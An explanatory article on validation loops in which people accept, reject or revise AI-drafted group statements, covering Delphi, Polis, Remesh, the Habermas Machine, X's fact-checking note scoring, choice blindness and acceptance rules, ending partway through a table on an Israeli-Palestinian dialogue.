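# Human validation of AI-drafted statements: does repeated acceptance and revision lead to genuine group agreement?

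## How a validation loop works

A validation loop is a procedure in which an AI system drafts statements and people judge them, and those judgements determine which statements are kept, revised or dropped. Researchers use such loops to help groups write joint positions on political questions. The social network X runs one for the fact-checking notes it shows under posts, and AI developers use related procedures when they ask people how a model should answer or which rules it should follow. In public deliberation, the loop usually produces a group statement, a text meant to express what the members of a group jointly accept.

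AI drafting is attractive mostly because it saves time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donor kidneys. Patients, doctors and others affected gave numerous rounds of feedback, and the new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that several of the same researchers built at Google DeepMind, writes a group statement in seconds.

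### The five parts

Every loop has a drafter, which writes the statements. The drafter is usually a single AI system, but it can be a person, such as the secretary of a committee. Some designs divide the drafting among several participants. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where each user has an AI agent, and any agent may add a candidate statement when it finds that an important position is missing.

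The validators are the people whose acceptance, rejection, rating or criticism the loop counts. Laboratory studies put them in groups of four or five, while online there may be thousands. A few recent systems use software instead of people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a loop with simulated lawmakers as validators, and Habermolt's agents rank statements for users who are absent and may not know about the discussion. Such a loop records a model's prediction of what people would accept, which can be poor. In one Habermolt discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase.

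An acceptance rule turns the individual responses into a verdict for the group. It may require a majority or unanimity, pick the statement with the best ratings, or use bridging, which favours statements that win support from people who usually disagree. Acceptance here means only a recorded response in favour, whatever the person's attitude.

If participants reject a statement, or the organisers want a better one, a revision rule determines what information the drafter gets for the next draft. The Habermas Machine uses the members' original opinions, the winning statement from the first round and the members' written criticisms of it. On Habermolt, which collects no criticisms, a user who dislikes the result edits the opinion or ranking their agent submitted, and the site recalculates the winner.

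The last part is the stopping rule. Organisers can stop when the responses show enough agreement, when they no longer change much, or after a set number of rounds. The software-engineering study *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) used the first rule with a panel of experts, counting consensus as reached once the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point and the ratings' standard deviation was at most 1.5. The Habermas Machine experiments ended after one round of criticism, and the simulated lawmakers always went through five rounds. A fixed number of rounds is easy to plan, but completing them is not evidence of agreement. Habermolt has no automatic stop, so the site's "consensus statement" is the one currently ranked first, and the next edit may change that.

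### One statement through two rounds

Suppose a town council wants to know what residents think about security cameras in the centre. Five residents each write a paragraph. Asha has had two break-ins at her shop and wants cameras soon. Bill wants them in the car park. Carmen is mildly in favour. Dan worries that the police will keep the recordings for years, and Edith objects to any filming of public streets.

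The organisers ask for ratings from 1 to 7 and count 5 or more as acceptance. A statement passes if four of the five residents accept it. The loop ends when a statement passes, or after three rounds.

The drafter writes a first text from the five paragraphs: "The town should install cameras in the centre to make people safer." Three residents accept it, one fewer than required. Dan writes that the text puts no limit on how long anyone keeps the recordings. Edith writes that people behave differently in a square when someone is filming them. The drafter uses the opinions, the failed text and the criticisms to write a second text: "The town should install cameras in the market square and the car park only. The council should delete recordings after 14 days, and the police should view them only to investigate a reported crime."

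| Resident | Rating of first draft | Rating of second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | 7 | 6 |
| Bill | 6 | 6 |
| Carmen | 5 | 5 |
| Dan | 3 | 5 |
| Edith | 2 | 2 |
| Accept (5 or more) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average | 4.6 | 4.8 |

The second draft passes because Dan raised his rating from 3 to 5, and the loop stops. The text changed more than the participants' opinions did. The average rating rose by 0.2 points, Asha likes the new version less because the cameras no longer cover her street, and Edith's rating is unchanged. "The group accepts" is correct under the rule the organisers chose, but if they had required unanimity, the drafter would now be writing a third version.

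That change is hard to interpret because the form records a 5 whatever his reason. The 14-day limit may have met his objection, in which case he agrees with the text as well as accepting it. He may instead have gone along with the majority, since he could tell from the second draft, without seeing any ratings, that most of the others wanted cameras. Or he may have wanted the session to end.

### What language models changed

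A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and then usually trained further to follow instructions. Because its input and output are both ordinary prose, an organiser can give it several hundred free-text opinions and ask for one statement that most of the writers could accept.

Earlier software could not do this. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) explain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that until the early 2020s, the leading programs for summarising text mostly picked out statistically important sentences and joined them together. Online deliberation platforms collected short statements from participants and votes on those statements, then ranked the results. If no resident had thought of deleting recordings after 14 days, voting could not have produced that compromise.

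Developers train language models to predict how a particular person would rate a text, based on what that person has written. The Habermas Machine writes a batch of candidate statements, 32 for example, and predicts how each group member would rank them. It shows people only the winner or the top few of this simulated election, so it eliminates most candidates before any person votes.

The move from ranking statements to writing them has drawn criticism. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that finds agreement among positions people have stated themselves from AI that writes the consensus statement, and warns that the second kind may replace deliberation, while the first supports it. The concern has some merit, because a statement that wins a vote on an older platform had at least one human author who presumably meant it. An AI-drafted statement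 may have no such author, so whether it expresses anyone's view depends on what the validators do with it.

### From Delphi to AI-drafted statements

Asking people for their judgement in rounds is much older than this software. In 1953, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, began questioning experts repeatedly and showing them summaries of the group's answers between rounds, as Dalkey recounts in *The Delphi Method* (1969). In one early exercise, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

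The procedure became known as Delphi, and Dalkey (1967) sets out its steps in *Delphi*. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously. The organisers send back the median answer and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and invite everyone to revise. Experts who remain far from the median must give their reasons, which the organisers summarise and circulate. Others reply with counter-arguments, and another round of estimates follows. The median of the final round becomes the group's answer. Dalkey expected some spread to remain and did not seek unanimity, partly to take pressure off dissenters. Present-day practitioners take the same approach. Steiner, in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, lists "aggregation, rather than forced agreement" as a key characteristic of the method.

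A validation loop mostly revises the text to suit the people, whereas in Dalkey's exercises the question stayed fixed and the experts' answers converged. On questions with a known answer, Dalkey found that the median moved towards the truth more often than not. When nobody could look up the answer, he could report only that opinions converged. A town's policy on cameras is a question of this second kind.

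Polis, in development since 2012, extends structured group input to large crowds and drops the fixed questionnaire. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include the software's makers, name Delphi among its forerunners. Participants write short statements, and others vote agree, disagree or pass on them one at a time. The software uses the votes to sort people into two to five opinion groups. To find common ground, it estimates, for each group, the probability that a member agrees with a statement, then multiplies the estimates. With two groups of equal size, a statement accepted by 95% of one group and 40% of the other has 67.5% support overall and scores 0.38. A statement accepted by 65% of each group has less overall support but ranks higher, with a score of 0.42. Polis is best known for its use in Taiwan, in a public consultation on how to regulate Uber.

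Remesh, a commercial platform, works similarly but as a guided conversation. A moderator asks an open question, participants answer in their own words, and each then votes on a small share of the other answers. Software predicts the missing votes to estimate support for every answer. Revel and Pénigaud report that these predictions are 75 to 80% accurate.

AI-drafted group statements date from *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Small groups in Britain wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. One model wrote 16 candidate statements, another predicted how much each member would agree with each one, and the members rated the candidate with the best predicted result for the group. People preferred the model's statements to the best opinion written by a human more than 65% of the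 time. When the researchers left some members' opinions out of the draft without telling them, those members were more likely to dissent, so the statements depended on what people had written.

In one example, about speed limits, two participants thought the current limits were mostly fine, while a third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The model wrote a statement saying that the current limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter near pedestrians, and that people need to be educated about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement keeps the third participant's argument but attaches it to a conclusion that this participant had not drawn.

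Members of those groups could rate a statement but could not send it back for revision. A year later, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) described a fuller loop in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. They used Remesh to find answers with support across demographic groups, and had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, turn these into clauses of a policy for AI assistants. Experts revised the draft, a fresh sample of the public criticised it, the organisers revised it again, and a third sample voted. Final support ranged from 75 to 81% across three topics, including medical advice. In 2024 the Habermas Machine used a single small group for both criticism and revision, so the people who had objected to a draft also judged the rewrite.

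### Why a loop stops

The loop ended with four of the five residents accepting the statement. The simplest explanation is that all four agree with it, but someone may have given in. Dalkey already suspected this of his experts. He named social pressure, rethinking and new information as causes of their convergence, but could not tell how much each contributed.

People may also leave partway through. If Edith had closed her browser after the first round, the second draft would have passed with four votes out of four and been recorded as unanimous. On Polis, anyone can leave at any time, and *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, found that participants had access to less than half of the statements. Support for a statement on Polis is measured only among the people who were still voting when it came up.

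Or the text may have become too vague to reject. Even Edith might accept "The town should use cameras responsibly and respect privacy", but the council would learn nothing from it. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that experts' answers may likewise settle on generalised statements once consensus is the goal.

Vagueness may win less support than one would expect. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) scored statements by how far simulated readers disagreed about what each would permit in concrete cases. In four Polis datasets, the more ambiguous statements did not consistently win wider support across opinion groups. Among statements from the Habermas Machine, greater ambiguity went with fewer people agreeing strongly and more agreeing slightly or staying neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. The evidence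 is correlational, and the simulated readers matched human ones only moderately well in the one field where the researchers compared them. The study also compares different statements on a topic, so it doesn't show what happens when a drafter rewrites a single text to meet objections. If the pattern does hold there, a vaguer draft would lower some ratings from 7 to 5 without winning Edith over, and the number of acceptances would stay the same under a rule that counts every rating of 5 or more.

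## What a person's acceptance of a statement expresses

Dan's 5 for the second camera draft is easier to interpret if we know what the form asked, because a question's wording affects which attitude people report. Suppose the drafter gives up on a compromise and writes a third text: "Residents disagree about cameras in the town centre. Supporters expect fewer break-ins. Opponents think that filming changes how people behave in public." Edith opposes the cameras, but she can accept every word of this.

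| Question on the form | Edith's likely answer | Attitude it records |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally agree with this statement? | Yes | Endorsement of the text, which takes no side on cameras |
| Is this a fair summary of what the group said? | Yes | Recognition of a fair summary |
| Which do you prefer, this or the second draft? | This | Preference between the options shown |
| Could you live with this as the group's position? | Yes, because it installs nothing | Willingness to put up with the result |
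| Is this helpful? | Perhaps, for a newcomer to the debate | Judgement that the text is useful |

The council could truthfully report that all five residents accept the third text, as long as nobody takes this as support for cameras. Political theorists use the term "meta-consensus" for an agreed account of a disagreement. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) treats meta-consensus as a reasonable aim for online consultations, where pressing for full agreement could hide real conflict.

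A person can accept an ordinary proposal in one sense and reject it in another. Edith may grant that "The town should install cameras" is a fair summary of what most residents want, and still disagree with it. She gave the first two drafts a 2 each, so if she were asked only which one she preferred, her answer would be recorded as support for a text she rejects. Remesh therefore asks participants separately whether they agree with an answer and which of two answers they prefer. X asks raters whether a note is helpful, and a rater can say yes because the note links to a good source, while still thinking the post was right.

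People can accept a text while only tolerating parts of it. Konya and colleagues used Remesh to develop a policy for AI medical advice. In the final vote, 75% of about 1,000 Americans supported the whole policy, but only 63% supported the clause that has the assistant offer research findings instead of a diagnosis. At least 12% of participants therefore supported the policy without supporting that clause.

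Acceptance also depends on when people are asked. Konya and colleagues asked people whether they supported a policy before and after rating its clauses one by one, and support rose every time. They interpret the rise as a sign of deliberation, which it may be, but people may also find it awkward to reject a policy just after approving most of its clauses.

### Answers people did not mean, or did not give

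Some people agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or to save effort. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and they test for it by giving half the respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 10 of 100 residents agree with whatever they read and the other 90 split evenly on whether the town should install cameras. Then 55 will agree with a statement that it should, and 55 would also agree if shown the opposite statement instead. A validation loop normally shows people only the drafter's version, so acquiescence adds support to whatever the drafter wrote. Asking people to choose between opposite statements avoids this bias, but then the form records a preference rather than acceptance.

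Even people who answer carefully may not hold firmly to what they said. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A slip of paper with the original statements covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and revealed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now saw the same rating beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two reversed ones.

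Participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversals of abstract principles and 49% of those on current political issues. Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. This failure to notice a switched answer is called choice blindness. Three raters judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and all agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. People with extreme opinions did somewhat better, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9.

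During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a similar trick with 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions. The experimenter changed about seven answers for each of 113 voters and asked them to justify around four of the changed ones. Voters corrected 22% of these. When the experimenter added up the altered answers, 92% of the voters accepted a total that put them in the opposing coalition. Their voting intentions moved towards that coalition by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points among 47 voters who discussed their real answers. The study's best-known figure is that 48% were open to changing coalitions, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and only 10% crossed from one firm side to the other.

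The effect on votes has not been replicated everywhere. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they had not detected the change, so some trace of the original opinion seems to survive. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least briefly. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the method could also shift religious attitudes.

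People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 64 people to choose between pictures, then showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials and asked them to explain their choice. Participants often kept quiet about swaps they had noticed, and their pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they reported the swap. Photographs and faces may be easier to remember than a rating of a moral principle, so the result does not settle what happened in the park. But Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported swaps more often when the experimenter seemed unreliable, which also suggests that people sometimes stay silent for social reasons.

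Under either explanation, the person has let a wrong answer stand, which is a problem for anyone who counts acceptances. The closest parallel in a validation loop is when software shows people a summary of their own view. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 Habermolt users had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted. Some of the other 83 were presumably happy with what they read, but the figure would be the same if they had never looked. The experiments are less informative about a group statement such as the second camera draft, because nobody told Dan he had already agreed to it.

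### Breadth of support and quality of content

Readers can interpret a vague text in different ways. Asha can take "use cameras responsibly" as permission for a camera outside her shop, and Edith can take it as a reason to have none. Once the text says whether a particular street should have a camera, one of them has to disagree. The Polis data described earlier suggest that vagueness wins over fewer people than this reasoning implies, but writers who are rewarded for gaining support still try it.

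Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, with a $50 bonus for those whose proposals won the most predicted support. GPT-4.1, a language model, predicted how 90 interviewed Americans would react to each draft. One group of students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while the other saw only the distribution of predicted support. In both groups, predicted support started near 50% and rose to about 70 to 75%.

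Ravi and colleagues scored the quality of each text separately, with the formula

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

V is 1 for a serious proposal and 0 for anything else. S is up to three points for specificity, J is up to two points for justification, and P is 1 if the text acknowledges an opposing view. "The town should use cameras responsibly and respect privacy" would get one point for specificity and nothing more, so Q would be 0.11. The second camera draft would get three points for specificity, so its Q would be 0.33 even though it gives no reasons.

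Students who heard the reasons averaged 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the others. That difference just missed statistical significance, but the students who heard the reasons acknowledged other perspectives significantly more often. One student in the other group described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". This tactic may have worked better on GPT-4.1 than it would on people. GPT-4.1 had correctly predicted 82% of the interviewees' positions on the original proposals, but the interviewees did not vote on what the students wrote.

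Low and colleagues compared ways of writing Habermolt's consensus statements, using ten of the site's discussions. Two AI judges compared how well each statement and a plain AI summary represented the participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on the statement. The site's own winning statements scored well on representation but only 2.2 and 1.5 on usefulness for policy. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 on usefulness. Low and colleagues conclude that representation and usefulness conflict, but the two judges' results differed on how much. GPT-5.4 mini rated the specific statements more representative than the plain summary in only 26% of comparisons, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%, close to the 93% it gave the site's own winning statements.

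### Votes that nobody cast

Like Remesh, Polis fills in missing votes. Polis gives each missing vote the statement's average before sorting people into opinion groups, while Remesh predicts missing votes from the wording of the answers and the pattern of votes. Even predictions that are mostly right can mislead, because the errors can be concentrated on one statement. Lequeu and colleagues give an example in which software predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly but estimates support for a proposal at 40% when it is actually 80%.

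They then tested several prediction methods on 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and the platform Make.org. A method's accuracy in predicting individual votes explained only about 5% of the variation in how well it preserved the proposals' approval rates. No method kept the approval rates of 95% of the proposals within a plausible range in any consultation. Even the best method's estimate of approval in the worst-predicted group was off by about 22 percentage points on average. Some of that error may be noise, because the comparison used a limited set of held-back votes and kept only the largest error for each proposal. Noise of this kind is hard to report to the public. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists putting a margin of error on a total that includes inferred votes as an unsolved problem.

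Predicted rankings raise the same difficulty when they count as votes. The Habermas Machine uses them only to shortlist drafts, but on Habermolt the agents' rankings decide the winner. When someone adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking, where it stays until the agent next updates that ranking. A user can therefore count as preferring a statement to half of its rivals before the user or the agent has read it. The middle is too high for a statement that most users would hate, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased starting point.

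An AI representative can also leave out a person's reservations. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the criticism that a particular participant would make of a draft group statement. They used data from 2,290 people in Britain who took part in discussions mediated by the Habermas Machine. One participant accepted some form of wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model included this warning when writing for the participant, but the smaller one left it out, expressing agreement and saying that the draft captured the nuances well.

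Jarrett and colleagues consider a representative good if the group ends up with a statement that its members value as much as the one their own criticisms would have produced. The trained models did well on this test, with little or no loss in predicted agreement. But a model supplied the agreement scores, and the researchers observed that the mediator tends to ignore unusual criticisms. A representative can therefore leave out a person's objection and still pass the test if the mediator would have ignored that objection anyway.

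### When every participant is a model

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared groups of AI personas with the human groups they represented, which had discussed a logic puzzle in an online chat. In the puzzle, participants see cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and decide which ones to turn over to test a rule such as "every vowel has an even number on the back". The correct answer is the vowels and the odd numbers, and many people get it wrong. Shao recreated 100 of these groups with one AI agent per person, gave each agent that person's answer from before the discussion, and let the agents talk.

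How often the human groups agreed depends on how one counts the participants who never posted, about a fifth of the total. The share of groups in full agreement was 24% if those participants' last recorded selections count, and 57% if only people who posted count. Agents almost never stayed silent, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every human posted. Full agreement there was 51.1% for people, 85.2% for agents in the model's ordinary chat mode and 95.6% for agents in its reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results. The planned comparison, across all 100 groups, gave larger gaps, but silent humans inflated them. A third comparison, using the answers people had submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps as the 45 groups.

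Agents in chat mode seem to have persuaded one another to agree. Only 31% of their groups agreed when the agents could not see each other's messages, compared with 87% when they could. Agreement also did not mean that the groups had found the right answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, so that the model was less likely to recognise a famous puzzle, 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

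Results from a puzzle with a correct solution are weak evidence about a dispute over cameras. Shao also tried the method on five classroom groups in Japan, 20 people in all, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents moved less from their assigned opinions than the students had from theirs, and the agents' opinions converged less. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but an organiser who replaced the town's residents with personas could not know in advance whether the result would overstate or understate the residents' agreement.

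## Rules that turn individual acceptances into a group verdict

Different acceptance rules can pick different winners from the same responses.

Suppose ten residents respond to three statements. Six of them broadly support cameras and four broadly oppose them.

1. The town should install cameras across the centre.
2. The town should install cameras in the car park only.
3. The town should install no cameras until residents have voted on them.

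All six supporters and one opponent accept statement 1. Four supporters and two opponents accept statement 2. All four opponents accept statement 3, but no supporter does.

| Rule | What "the group accepts" means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half accept it, and no rival has more acceptances | Statement 1, with 7 of 10 |
| Supermajority of two thirds | At least two thirds accept it | Statement 1 |
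| Unanimity | Everyone accepts it | None |
| Ranked choice | It wins a count of everyone's rankings | Depends on the rankings |
| Bridging, by highest minimum | Its acceptance rate in the least favourable camp beats that of its rivals | Statement 2, with at least 50% in each camp |
| Proportional slate of two | The two statements together represent the group's main positions | Statements 1 and 3 |

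Majority and supermajority rules both ignore which camp people belong to, but a supermajority requires a larger share to agree, like the council's earlier requirement of four residents out of five. Unanimity gives everyone a veto. When nothing passes, the town stays as it is, so here unanimity favours the opponents of cameras.

Ranked-choice rules need more information than acceptances contain, because the same acceptances can fit rankings that produce different winners. Suppose all six supporters put statement 3 last, and all four opponents put it first. If the supporters all put statement 1 first, it wins with a majority of first choices. But if the four supporters who accept both camera plans prefer the car park plan, statement 2, and three of the opponents also rank it above statement 1, then statement 2 beats statement 1 by seven votes to three and statement 3 by six to four.

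The Habermas Machine uses a ranked-choice rule called the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and can name a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to Revel and Pénigaud, its designers chose the method partly because adding a near-copy of one statement does not change whether a different statement wins. That is useful when a drafter writes dozens of similar candidates.

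Bridging compares acceptance rates within camps. All supporters but only 25% of opponents accept statement 1, while 67% of supporters and 50% of opponents accept statement 2. Statement 2 ranks first whether we compare the lower of each statement's two rates or multiply the two rates, as Polis does. Both methods give the smaller camp as much weight as the larger one, and one opponent's vote moves the opponents' rate by 25 points, while one supporter's vote moves the supporters' rate by only 17. The result therefore depends on how the organisers or their software define the camps.

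With statements 1 and 3 on the slate, everyone accepts at least one. Statements 1 and 2 would leave at least one opponent without a statement they accept, and statements 2 and 3 would do the same to two supporters. A slate does not imply that the group agrees, and its statements may contradict each other. These contradictions are deliberate, unlike those that can arise when a group accepts several statements one at a time.

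### How X scores a fact-checking note

X describes its rule simply: a note appears under a post if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. The first version of the system, called Birdwatch, used a supermajority instead, and a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". That is easy to reach if most of the raters come from one side. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, report that people were more likely to rate notes on posts from accounts they followed. They replaced the supermajority with a model that predicts each rating:

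predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The global mean, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for more generous raters. The note intercept, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness score. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, place the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software infers this scale from who agrees with whom, without labels for who is on the left or right. It chooses all these numbers to match the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values.

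A high note intercept indicates support across viewpoints, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the global mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each has a factor of −1 or +1. If everyone rates a note helpful, every rating is 0.5 above the mean. The note factor cannot account for this, because it raises the prediction for one side only by lowering it for the other, so the 0.5 goes into the note intercept. If the raters with a factor of −1 say "helpful" and those with +1 say "not helpful", an intercept of 0 and a note factor of −0.5 fit every rating exactly.

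A harder case is a note that only the raters at −1 have seen, and that all of them like. A note intercept of 0.5 would fit these ratings, but so would a note factor of −0.5. The result depends on the penalties, and Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. With many ratings, the combination with the lowest total penalty is an intercept of about 0.08 and a factor of about −0.42, so support from one side alone barely raises the score.

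X's main scorer gives a note helpful status only if the note's intercept is at least 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass other checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X runs other scorers too, including one introduced in late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings. About 9% of notes become public, on average 26 hours after the post. AI systems may also write notes, but only people rate them.

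The penalty also makes the score depend on how many people rate a note. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that show no helpfulness beyond what the model predicts. In the simplified case, a note that everyone likes scores 0.35 after 20 ratings and reaches 0.40 only after 36. One more "helpful" rating can then push it back below the threshold, which an extra acceptance could never do under majority rule. If the rater is so generous that the model predicts a rating of 0.8 before accounting for the note's quality, the new rating adds only 0.2 of unexplained support. This lowers the average, and the score falls to just under 0.40.

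Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed all the main scorer's other checks, and found that 34% had good enough ratings but too few of them. He proposes publishing a note, subject to some safeguards, when its evidence is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes X has already published, on each of eight measures of support, opposition and rater numbers. In a test on 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Raters whom X had picked at random gave these notes favourable ratings 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's rule published. Adding the rule to X's system would make it harder for one hostile account to suppress a note, but easier for a few coordinated accounts to promote one.

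Bridging can only cover disagreements that the model represents. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7% of those with the most. In X's single-axis model, the notes in the latter group appear only slightly divisive and not very helpful, although people at one end of the second axis like them. Adding the second axis would show what the dispute is about, but it would not automatically publish these notes, because their intercepts stay low in both versions of the model.

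### Slates written by a language model

Polis selects from statements that participants have written. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend the choice to any statement a language model could write. Their process uses two kinds of query. A discriminative query returns the rating a particular person would give a particular statement. A generative query takes a group and a number r, and returns the statement that gets the highest possible rating from the r-th most satisfied member. If r is the size of the group, the query maximizes the least satisfied member's rating, whereas if r is 1, the statement only has to please one person.

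To represent 100 people with five statements, the process first searches for the statement that does best for some group of 20. It adds this statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on until the slate has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that, if the model answers both queries perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. This means that n people can be divided equally among the k statements so that no group of n/k or more has a shared complaint. A group has a shared complaint if every member would rate the same other statement at or above a certain level but rates their assigned statement below that level.

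The guarantee does not protect small groups. With ten residents and two statements, a group needs five members to claim a statement, so the four opponents of cameras cannot claim one. If the three statements were the only options, a slate of statements 1 and 2 would also satisfy the condition.

The first version of the process needs a prompt that covers everyone's opinions, which is impractical for a whole country. Fish and colleagues also prove that, if people's preferences are not arbitrarily complex, a random sample in each round is very likely to be enough, and the required sample size does not grow with the population.

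An August 2024 trial of the process covered abortion policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the queries using the written views of 100 US residents. When two actual ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time. The final slate had five statements. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

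A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each one to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 54 said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", the top two of seven levels. Only one person chose a level below "well". High ratings were to be expected because the researchers assigned people after seeing their ratings. For comparison, the researchers matched people in the same way to a slate that GPT-4o wrote in one step from the same opinions. With that slate, 78 people chose the top two levels, six fewer than with the more elaborate process. Across both slates, the average rating of a statement was below "well", which is unsurprising when the statements take opposing positions.

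In a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) drop the assumption of perfect answers. Their model allows predicted ratings to be off by a fixed amount. It also allows the generated statement to have fewer supporters than the best one, satisfy them less, or use the available length poorly. As these errors grow, the guarantee gradually weakens, so a group must be larger, or its complaint more serious, before it has a claim.

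The follow-up also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. With 200 people and a budget of 100 words, a 20-word statement requires the support of 40 people. This rule prevents a slate from making a lopsided group look evenly divided. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, the majority view gets nine tenths of the space instead of half. The researchers' program, PROSE, beat four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality in tests with drug reviews and a Polis discussion. The tests used existing texts, so the satisfaction scores were predictions.

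Organisers can also require a bridging rule to represent every large, cohesive group, which may lower bridging scores only slightly. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) compares selections of eight comments from Remesh discussions. On two of the questions, choosing purely by support across groups gave bridging scores only 5% and 2% higher than choosing with this requirement.

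### The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a use of bridging during a war. From April to July 2024, the researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, and more than 100 of its peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel each held a separate dialogue first. These identified shared values and "red lines", meaning conduct that would make further talks impossible. One red line for Israeli Jews was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. After discussing it, facilitators and stakeholders from both sides agreed that it barred people from calling the attack morally right but allowed them to explain its causes.

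About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue, which had four steps:

1. Participants answered questions on Remesh in Hebrew, Arabic or English and voted on one another's answers. Software translated the answers and predicted the missing votes.
2. The organisers selected answers with a high minimum level of agreement across groups. They added others that did well under X's formula, in case a wrong prediction for one small subgroup had excluded a good answer.
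3. GPT-4 extracted the distinct ideas and wrote a statement for each, keeping participants' words where possible. Native speakers and representatives of all sides reviewed the drafts.
4. Every participant rated and ranked all the final statements. This vote used no predictions.

The three groups differed in size, so the organisers weighted them equally in the results. They reported the lowest agreement among the groups and an instant-runoff ranking, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices.

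| Audience | Statement, shortened | Lowest agreement in any group | Runoff rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
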